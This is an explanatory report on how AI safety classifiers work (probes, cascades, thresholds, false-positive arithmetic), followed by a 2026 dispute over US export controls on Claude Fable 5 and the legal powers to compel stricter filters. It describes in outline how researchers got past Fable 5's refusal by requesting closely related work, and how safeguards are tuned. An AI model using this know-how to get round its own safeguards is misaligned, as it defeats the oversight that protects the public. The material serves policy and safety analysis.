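# Government Powers to Require Stricter AI Safety Classifiers, and How Well the Classifiers Work

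## What is a safety classifier, and what makes one stricter?

A safety classifier is an automated system that detects harmful requests to an AI model, or harmful answers from it, so that the company running the model can block them. It works alongside the main model, the large language model that writes the answers, and is usually much smaller and cheaper to run. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use classifiers on their most capable models, mainly to stop people getting help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Classifiers also screen for more familiar kinds of harmful content. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes real-time checks on text, images and audio, and blocks on sexual content involving minors.

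Companies also train the main model to refuse harmful requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, that this is not enough because current training methods do not hold up well against people trying to defeat them. Developers therefore layer several imperfect safeguards, so that one can stop what another lets through. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence-in-depth in *International AI Safety Report*.

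Governments have begun to care how strict safety classifiers are. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a stricter classifier before the controls ended. A company can make a classifier stricter in several different ways, but most of them also block more harmless work.

### The path of one request

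Suppose a user pastes code into a chatbot and asks it to find the security flaws. The request is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The code's owner needs the answer to fix the flaws, but a thief could use it to break in.

Many systems start with an input check, in which a classifier scores the request before the main model responds and blocks it if the score is high enough. If the request passes, the main model may still refuse it, because its developer trained it to refuse certain tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

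More checks run while the model answers. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, classifiers track the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either ends the answer or resumes it. Every conversation also goes through a two-tier scan. A fast classifier tests only whether the topic falls within biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner", a model that OpenAI trained for this job, places the answer in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

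When a classifier blocks a request, the system can either refuse it or fall back, which means sending it to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 uses fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how a biology request that sets off the classifier goes to Claude Opus 5, which has less knowledge that a weapon-maker could use. Businesses that build their own software on Claude receive a normal response with a "refusal" label and the policy area, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*. They can then send the request to another model themselves or have Anthropic's system do so automatically, as Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains. Fallback makes a mistaken block less harmful, because someone who wants their own code checked still gets a list of flaws, though from a model that may miss the subtle ones.

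OpenAI also looks beyond individual conversations. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and sometimes go to a human reviewer, who may restrict or ban them.

### Kinds of classifier

The simplest way to divide classifiers is by the text they check. An input classifier scores the user's request. An output classifier scores the answer alone, so it works less well when the answer makes full sense only alongside the request. An exchange classifier scores the request first, then rescores the growing answer batch by batch, taking the request into account. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes replacing a pair of input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. Red-teamers, people the company recruits to defeat its safeguards, then found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities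 per attempt, but the checking took 50% more computing power.

Cost limits which classifiers are practical. The obvious way to build a good one is to prompt a second large language model to check the text for harm. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first.

A probe is the cheap alternative. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe reuses that list, which the main model has already produced. In its simplest form the calculation is

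score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is a matching list of weights fixed during training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model.

A classifier that scores every token needs a way to combine the scores. A single token can score high for no good reason, so Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. But a harmful passage in a very long document barely changes the average over the entire prompt, and Kramár and colleagues get better results from taking the highest-scoring short stretch. Probes also inherit what the main model has learned. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a study of such probes, warns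 that biases in the model or its data could lead to heavier filtering of particular topics or writing styles.

Most large systems now use a cascade, which combines classifiers that need little compute with ones that need more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the first stage is a probe with two cut-offs. A score below the lower one lets the request through, a score above the upper one blocks it, and anything in between goes to a language model for a second check. Because the first stage mostly escalates requests rather than refusing them, it can be oversensitive without causing many wrong refusals. In a month-long trial of Anthropic's cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

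### From a written list to a trained filter

Behind the classifier is a document that lists what to allow and what to forbid. Anthropic calls it a constitution. In a post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
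| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow |

The user's request to find flaws in a few hundred lines of code could fall into either of the middle two rows. It is low-risk if widely available models could find the flaws, and high-risk if only a top expert could. The wording could be the same in both cases, so some requests would be hard to classify even with a perfectly drafted list.

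Developers turn the list into a classifier by training a model on labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues used a constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to generate synthetic exchanges, each labelled harmful or harmless, and further trained a small Claude model on them. Google DeepMind trained its cyber probes on attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled, ordinary coding and chat traffic, and harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. The look-alikes matter because without them a classifier can do well in training simply by reacting to hacking vocabulary.

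Changing the list therefore means retraining the classifier. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution for Fable 5 to specify in detail which harmless uses are allowed. It took comments from inside and outside experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested the result. The work took several weeks.

### Thresholds, errors and base rates

A classifier gives each request or answer a score and blocks those that score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. It can make two kinds of mistake at any threshold. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless requests and answers that it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful ones that it lets through.

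Developers set the threshold by deciding how many errors of each kind they will accept. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. They weighted a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as a percentage point of false positives on harmless security questions. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and because they considered an occasional wrong block on a security question acceptable, though a security professional might have chosen differently.

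The rarity of attacks matters more than anything else in this arithmetic. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is in fact harmful. Take an illustrative service with 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and compare two settings of its classifier:

| Setting (illustrative) | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 95 | about 5,000 |
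| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 99 | about 50,000 |

The stricter setting catches four more harmful exchanges but wrongly blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 11,000 for each extra catch. Even at the looser setting, only about one block in 54 is correct. Wrong blocks outnumber correct ones despite an excellent catch rate and a tiny error rate on harmless exchanges, because there are 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

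Accepting 45,000 wrong blocks to catch four more harmful requests seems worthwhile if answering one of the four would have helped somebody release a pathogen, but absurd if all four were for a crude phishing email. It also matters who gets wrongly blocked, because some users are affected more than others. The probe selected by Kramár and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions.

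Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, which is probably harmless content that the company blocks on purpose to be surer of catching harmful content. A request therefore has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also makes some jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards) less harmful, because a weak one may reach only the content in the margin.

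The safety margin makes published false positive rates hard to compare, because developers may not count harmless questions that they block on purpose. Under the definition above, those blocks are false positives. But for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic described false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". It reported choosing a wider safety margin for that model and also getting fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The two statements are easier to reconcile if deliberate blocks do not count. It is also unclear how dual-use work is counted, since blocking a virologist's legitimate question may be treated as correct.

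### Four ways to be stricter

The quickest way to make a classifier stricter is to lower its threshold, which requires no retraining. Every exchange that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one, so neither the number of correct blocks nor the number of mistaken ones can fall. The two settings in the illustrative table differ in their thresholds.

A company can instead widen the list of forbidden content. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-6 Astra restrict some dual-use help beyond what the model is trained to refuse. A wider list covers more kinds of harm, but it also blocks some harmless requests that resemble them. Error rates from before and after the change aren't comparable, because an answer that was correct to allow under the old list may count as a miss under the new one.

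Better training is the only one of the four changes that can reduce both kinds of error at once, because it improves how well the scores separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The gain can come from more realistic examples, a better design or a second classifier that makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. Between Anthropic's older system and its newest, the share of traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities fell by nearly three quarters. However, the version just before the newest refused only 0.036%, so some of the last improvement in robustness may have come from blocking more.

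Anthropic's biology update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, but Anthropic had narrowed the list and retrained the classifier at the same time, so the reduction cannot all be attributed to better training. On misses, the company said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

The remaining option is to apply the same classifier to more models, products or users. OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the model's safeguards may sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Under trusted access, the company applies looser filters to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

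Which accounts a classifier covers affects the base rate, and therefore the number of wrong blocks for each extra harmful exchange caught. Suppose that one exchange in 1,000 is harmful among suspicious accounts, instead of one in 100,000. If the error rates stayed the same, moving from the looser setting to the stricter one would add about 112 wrong blocks per extra catch rather than 11,000. The error rates would probably change a little, since such accounts are likely to include many security professionals whose harmless questions look like attacks. Even so, a strict setting for a small, well-chosen group could catch many more harmful exchanges per wrong block than the same setting for everyone.

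## What happened when the US government objected to Claude Fable 5's filters?

The export controls that forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 did not set a standard for its classifier. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether Amazon's researchers had found a serious vulnerability in the classifier and whether Anthropic had refused to fix it.

### The release and the Amazon report

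On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public and had classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity work or, SC Media reported at launch, passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic had started the programme in April with an earlier Mythos model, which it considered too good at hacking to release to the public.

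In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, because it thought no developer could yet prevent them all.

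Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but the researchers got it to do closely related work on the same code. They then turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs the firm Luta Security, and she described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She regards all of this as ordinary defensive work.

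Anthropic's description of what the model produced changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that the model had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The addition matters because exploit development is on Anthropic's list of work that Fable 5 should refuse.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on accounts from more than half a dozen people involved on various sides, reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading model.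 At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to sources cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was told to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat" and was given no further details.

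At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Export rules also count sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

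Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. He replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected on a call that evening that the company could no longer offer the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

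Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Bloomberg also saw a copy and concluded that Lutnick had given no basis for saying the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a general danger without connecting it to a particular event. In the passages the two agencies reported, Lutnick did not mention a classifier, an error rate or a test that Fable 5 had failed. Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak in conversation.

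### Two accounts of one finding

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is second-hand.

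Officials gave more detail, without their names, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and a source close to Anthropic disputed some of it there.

| Disputed point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government clear the release? | Anthropic failed to honour a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity | The government explicitly approved it | Each side's word; one source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the government "did not object" |
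| Did Amazon get past the filter? | Yes, and into dangerous capabilities | Yes, but only into a borderline area | Both sides accept that Fable 5 did the work; Moussouris, who read the paper, denies that it was a bypass |
| Could weaker models do the same? | Officials were unmoved by this argument | Yes, every model it tested | Anthropic's own tests; Moussouris broadly agrees |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, it dismissed the problem | No | Sacks's post and unnamed sources on both sides |
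| Did Chinese access to Mythos play a part? | Yes, according to a source who spoke to Semafor | Officials did not raise it in the talks about Fable 5 | One unnamed source against a company spokesperson |

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best evidence of how serious the finding was. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, these results would have given an attacker nothing that other models could not.

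But the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon used, which were already known or deliberately planted. Weak and strong models can both find easy flaws, so the result is weak evidence of what the technique would have got out of Fable 5 on harder ones. Sacks argued that it is hard to deny that a bypass is serious if it opens the way to a cyberweapon. His argument doesn't depend on what the researchers collected.

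thezvi, who thinks the order was absurd, proposed an experiment that could decide the matter. Someone would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would then try Amazon's technique on Fable 5 without knowing where to look, and compare the results with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did much better, Sacks would have a strong case. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it described were on the flaws in Amazon's report.

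The two sides agree on more about the alleged refusal than the table suggests. Fable 5 stayed up through Friday afternoon, and Anthropic argued to officials that the finding was simple and did not show a flaw in its safeguards. A source familiar with the administration's thinking took this to mean "no, we're not going to do anything". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. If the deadline was 90 minutes, a proper fix was impossible, because nobody can retrain and test a classifier that quickly. Anthropic could have lowered the classifier's threshold without retraining, or taken Fable 5 down while it argued. thezvi thought the company should have taken the model down, despite considering the government's complaint nonsense.

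### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible.

The government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and let Anthropic give the model to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and that Fable 5 was still restricted. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

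The version with fewer filters came back first, which makes sense if the government was willing to rely on knowing who its users were. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so preventing misuse depended mostly on its safeguards.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5, "working closely with the government", to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The company said the classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that anything it let through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure measures performance against one technique that Anthropic already knew about, not against attacks in general, and other techniques could be much more or less successful. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the figure was based on.

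The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Some increase was likely because the work Amazon got Fable 5 to do resembles what programmers ask for every day. Of the four ways to make a classifier stricter, this looks mostly like widening the list of what to block, through retraining. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction was too strong, at least for the one technique, but the acknowledged false positives support the second.

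When the new classifier blocks a request, the request still goes to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The stricter filter therefore probably withholds little help from an attacker when the flaws are as easy as those in Amazon's report. Its value depends on harder flaws that Fable 5 could find and Opus 4.8 could not, and there is the least evidence about Amazon's technique for those flaws.

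CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic is the only source for this claim. Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, explained the decision to lift the controls by citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, but he gave no test results.

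Even if the verdict is accurate, it is hard to use because it comes with no catch rate, no false positive rate and no description of the attacks that CAISI tried. It also applies equally to the old and new safeguards. If CAISI already thought the old filter was extraordinarily strong, its tests cannot explain why Fable 5 had to stay offline until it had a stricter one.

### Reactions

More than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June that asked the government to lift the restrictions. They worried mainly that defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. The order also shut out foreign allies. thezvi quotes reports that British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption and did not get one. An official told the New York Post that exempting any country would be "completely illogical".

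Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way.

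A third group accepted that governments should be able to stop dangerous releases but objected to how the US government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration had created a licensing regime with no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what is too dangerous. Anthropic took a similar position, supporting a government power to block unsafe deployments provided that a statute set out a transparent process based on technical facts. An administration official did tell Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. This rough threshold is based on a model's capability, so a developer could not use it to work out how strict a filter has to be.

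Members of Congress also asked questions about the order in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, describing it as a significant new use of export controls with implications for the rest of the AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lawyers doubted that the export rules covered remote access to a model.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter before it went out, which in his view the law did not require.

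### Did the government demand a stricter classifier?

There is decent evidence that the classifier helped end the controls. Sacks wrote on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Anthropic then built the patch with government involvement. Lutnick's phrase about the risks "now presented" suggests officials thought something had changed since 12 June.

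DW reports, citing a copy of the 30 June letter that Reuters had seen, that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Cybersecurity News (2026) lists these as detecting and reporting security risks, working with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclosing malicious use of Fable or Mythos. None of these formal terms sets a block rate or even requires Anthropic to keep the new classifier.

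The jailbreak may have been only part of the government's concern. A few weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order. The approved list of 26 June directly addressed who was using Mythos, which a better filter on Fable 5 would not have done.

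Most likely, the government got a stricter classifier by keeping the model offline until officials were satisfied, without writing down what would satisfy them. That gave Anthropic a reason to block too much. It was preparing to go public and losing customers every extra day the model was offline, and it could not know whether blocking the technique 90% of the time would have been enough. Wrongly blocking debugging requests did little harm by comparison, and most of that harm fell on users.

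Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't join the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Under that process, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic promised officials early access to both its models and their safeguards for testing before a broad release.

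Anthropic has since relaxed the filter on later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September with stronger hacking abilities than Fable 5, says that every user may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifier still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which are more likely to come from attackers. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to get Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws in code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, though it produced no working exploits. Anthropic did not count this as a failure, because its policy now permits both. Amazon's researchers had obtained very similar results from Fable 5 in June.

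## Can existing federal law in the United States compel stricter classifiers?

No federal agency has a clear power to order a stricter classifier on a general-purpose AI model, though the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could probably do so in some cases. The government can also withhold something a company needs until its classifier improves. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5, but its authority to do so was also doubtful.

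An agency that orders a safeguard has to specify what the safeguard must do. It might require that a classifier catch 95% of a fixed set of attacks while wrongly blocking no more than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The company then knows when it has complied, and a court can decide whether the demand is lawful. An agency that withholds a licence can keep refusing without specifying a standard. But it loses most of its leverage once it grants the licence, so the company may be free to loosen the classifier later.

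### What the Commerce Department relied on

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its is-informed letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

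Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing this, but considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

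The military-intelligence rule fits the danger that officials described better than it fits the order they issued, which covered Canadian programmers as well as Chinese intelligence officers. Officials could answer that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell the two apart, but that would be a better argument for identity checks than for a stricter classifier.

Both grounds cover only exports and similar transfers, so the order's legality depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable 5 answers a question.

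### Is answering a prompt an export?

Sending controlled technology out of the country is an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export. If an engineer in Texas shows a Chinese colleague the design of a controlled chip, the company has exported the design to China.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

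| What might count as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Foreign employees who work with them | The weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users are unaffected |
| Particular harmful answers | Foreign users who receive them | Most answers are harmless |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

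The export-law argument that matters most for classifiers is that a model's harmful answers could themselves be exports. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the controlled item is software for conducting cyberattacks, an answer explaining how to write it could count as technology, and giving that answer to a foreigner could be an export.

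Rozenshtein points out that, on this theory, a ban on all foreign access is justified only if Anthropic's filters don't work. If they don't, the government could say it had to block all foreign access because it couldn't rely on the company to block the dangerous part. Export law would give the government a reason to care how good a classifier is, but no power to regulate it. It also wouldn't settle how good a classifier must be, since every classifier misses something and the rules set no acceptable miss rate.

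Lutnick did not use this theory, which weakens it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he put the licence requirement on the two models, not on particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the models could help someone develop. BIS has also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, and an answer that nobody has asked for yet looks like potential access at most.

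The government could also argue that foreigners can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, so dismissing the danger in court would be awkward for the company. Harvard Law Review answers the argument with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though skilled engineers can laboriously work back from object code to source code.

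The analogy is good but not decisive, because distillation may be easier or reveal more. In any case, distillation would be a poor reason to demand a stricter cybersecurity classifier, because someone copying a model can learn a great deal from its answers to harmless questions, which the classifier is supposed to let through.

The best evidence against the government is BIS's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which it took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable 5 users receive the model's answers but not its weights or code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found that they were still on the bureau's website after the order.

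In January 2026, the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power, but the bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency may already have.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's essay, which came out after the letter was published, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement looks right, because Lutnick's order depended on the government's weakest claim, that it can control all access. The government's claim to control weights is strong, and its claim to control specific dangerous answers is arguable.

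Another option is emergency-powers law, which the Treasury already uses to ban some cloud services to Russia, but that law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical parameters for the models it wants to control, so that developers would know what triggers a licence requirement, which they did not know at the time of the order. Hoefer (2026) observes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI already tested leading models, but that no published standard linked its findings to any restriction.

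### The Legion LegalTech suit

Congress made export-control decisions hard to challenge by exempting them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to attack an agency's decision as arbitrary. Challengers are largely limited to arguing that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's developers included Canadians working from Canada, and that it described the harm from losing the models as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act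 and emergency-powers law, according to *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026). It also argued that Fable 5's answers were informational materials.

A week later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. It is unclear whether the suit has ended, or how. Before reaching Legion's arguments, a judge would have to decide whether the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to rule on. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the US District Court for the Western District of Texas, records that the government had argued in 2021 that a challenge to export controls on files for 3-D printed guns was moot because the agency no longer regulated them. Courts do not always accept this argument, because an official could otherwise drop a policy to avoid a ruling and then bring it back.

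The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which was long enough for Anthropic to train a stricter classifier but far too short for a court to decide most lawsuits. If withdrawing a control also ends the case, officials can use a legally doubtful order to get a stricter classifier without a judge deciding whether the order was lawful.

### Consumer protection

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception is the simpler case. If a company advertised that its classifier stopped 99% of attacks when it stopped only 60% in the company's own tests, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The company could fix this by improving the classifier, but it could also just stop making the claim.

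The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no false statement. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A chatbot that harms its own young users fits this test better than a model that helps somebody attack a power station. Because the test counts benefits, a company could defend a looser filter by showing how much useful work a stricter one would block.

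If the FTC won, it could order the company to adopt safeguards, but the order would have to be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data-security programme because the order did not specify clearly enough what the laboratory had to do. An order to run a "reasonable" classifier could fail for the same reason. An order that set a maximum error rate on a named test would be more likely to survive in court, but the FTC would first have to decide what that rate should be.

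The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of the White House's AI task force, which President Trump announced on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). His role connects the agency to AI policy but gives it no new legal powers.

### Defence powers and government contracts

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put national-defence orders ahead of other work, and lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the most powerful models share information with the government, including safety-test results. President Trump revoked that order in 2025. The power to collect information might let a president demand a classifier's error rates, but not require a company to change them. To order a stricter classifier, the government would have to argue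 that it is buying the classifier on a public chatbot for national defence.

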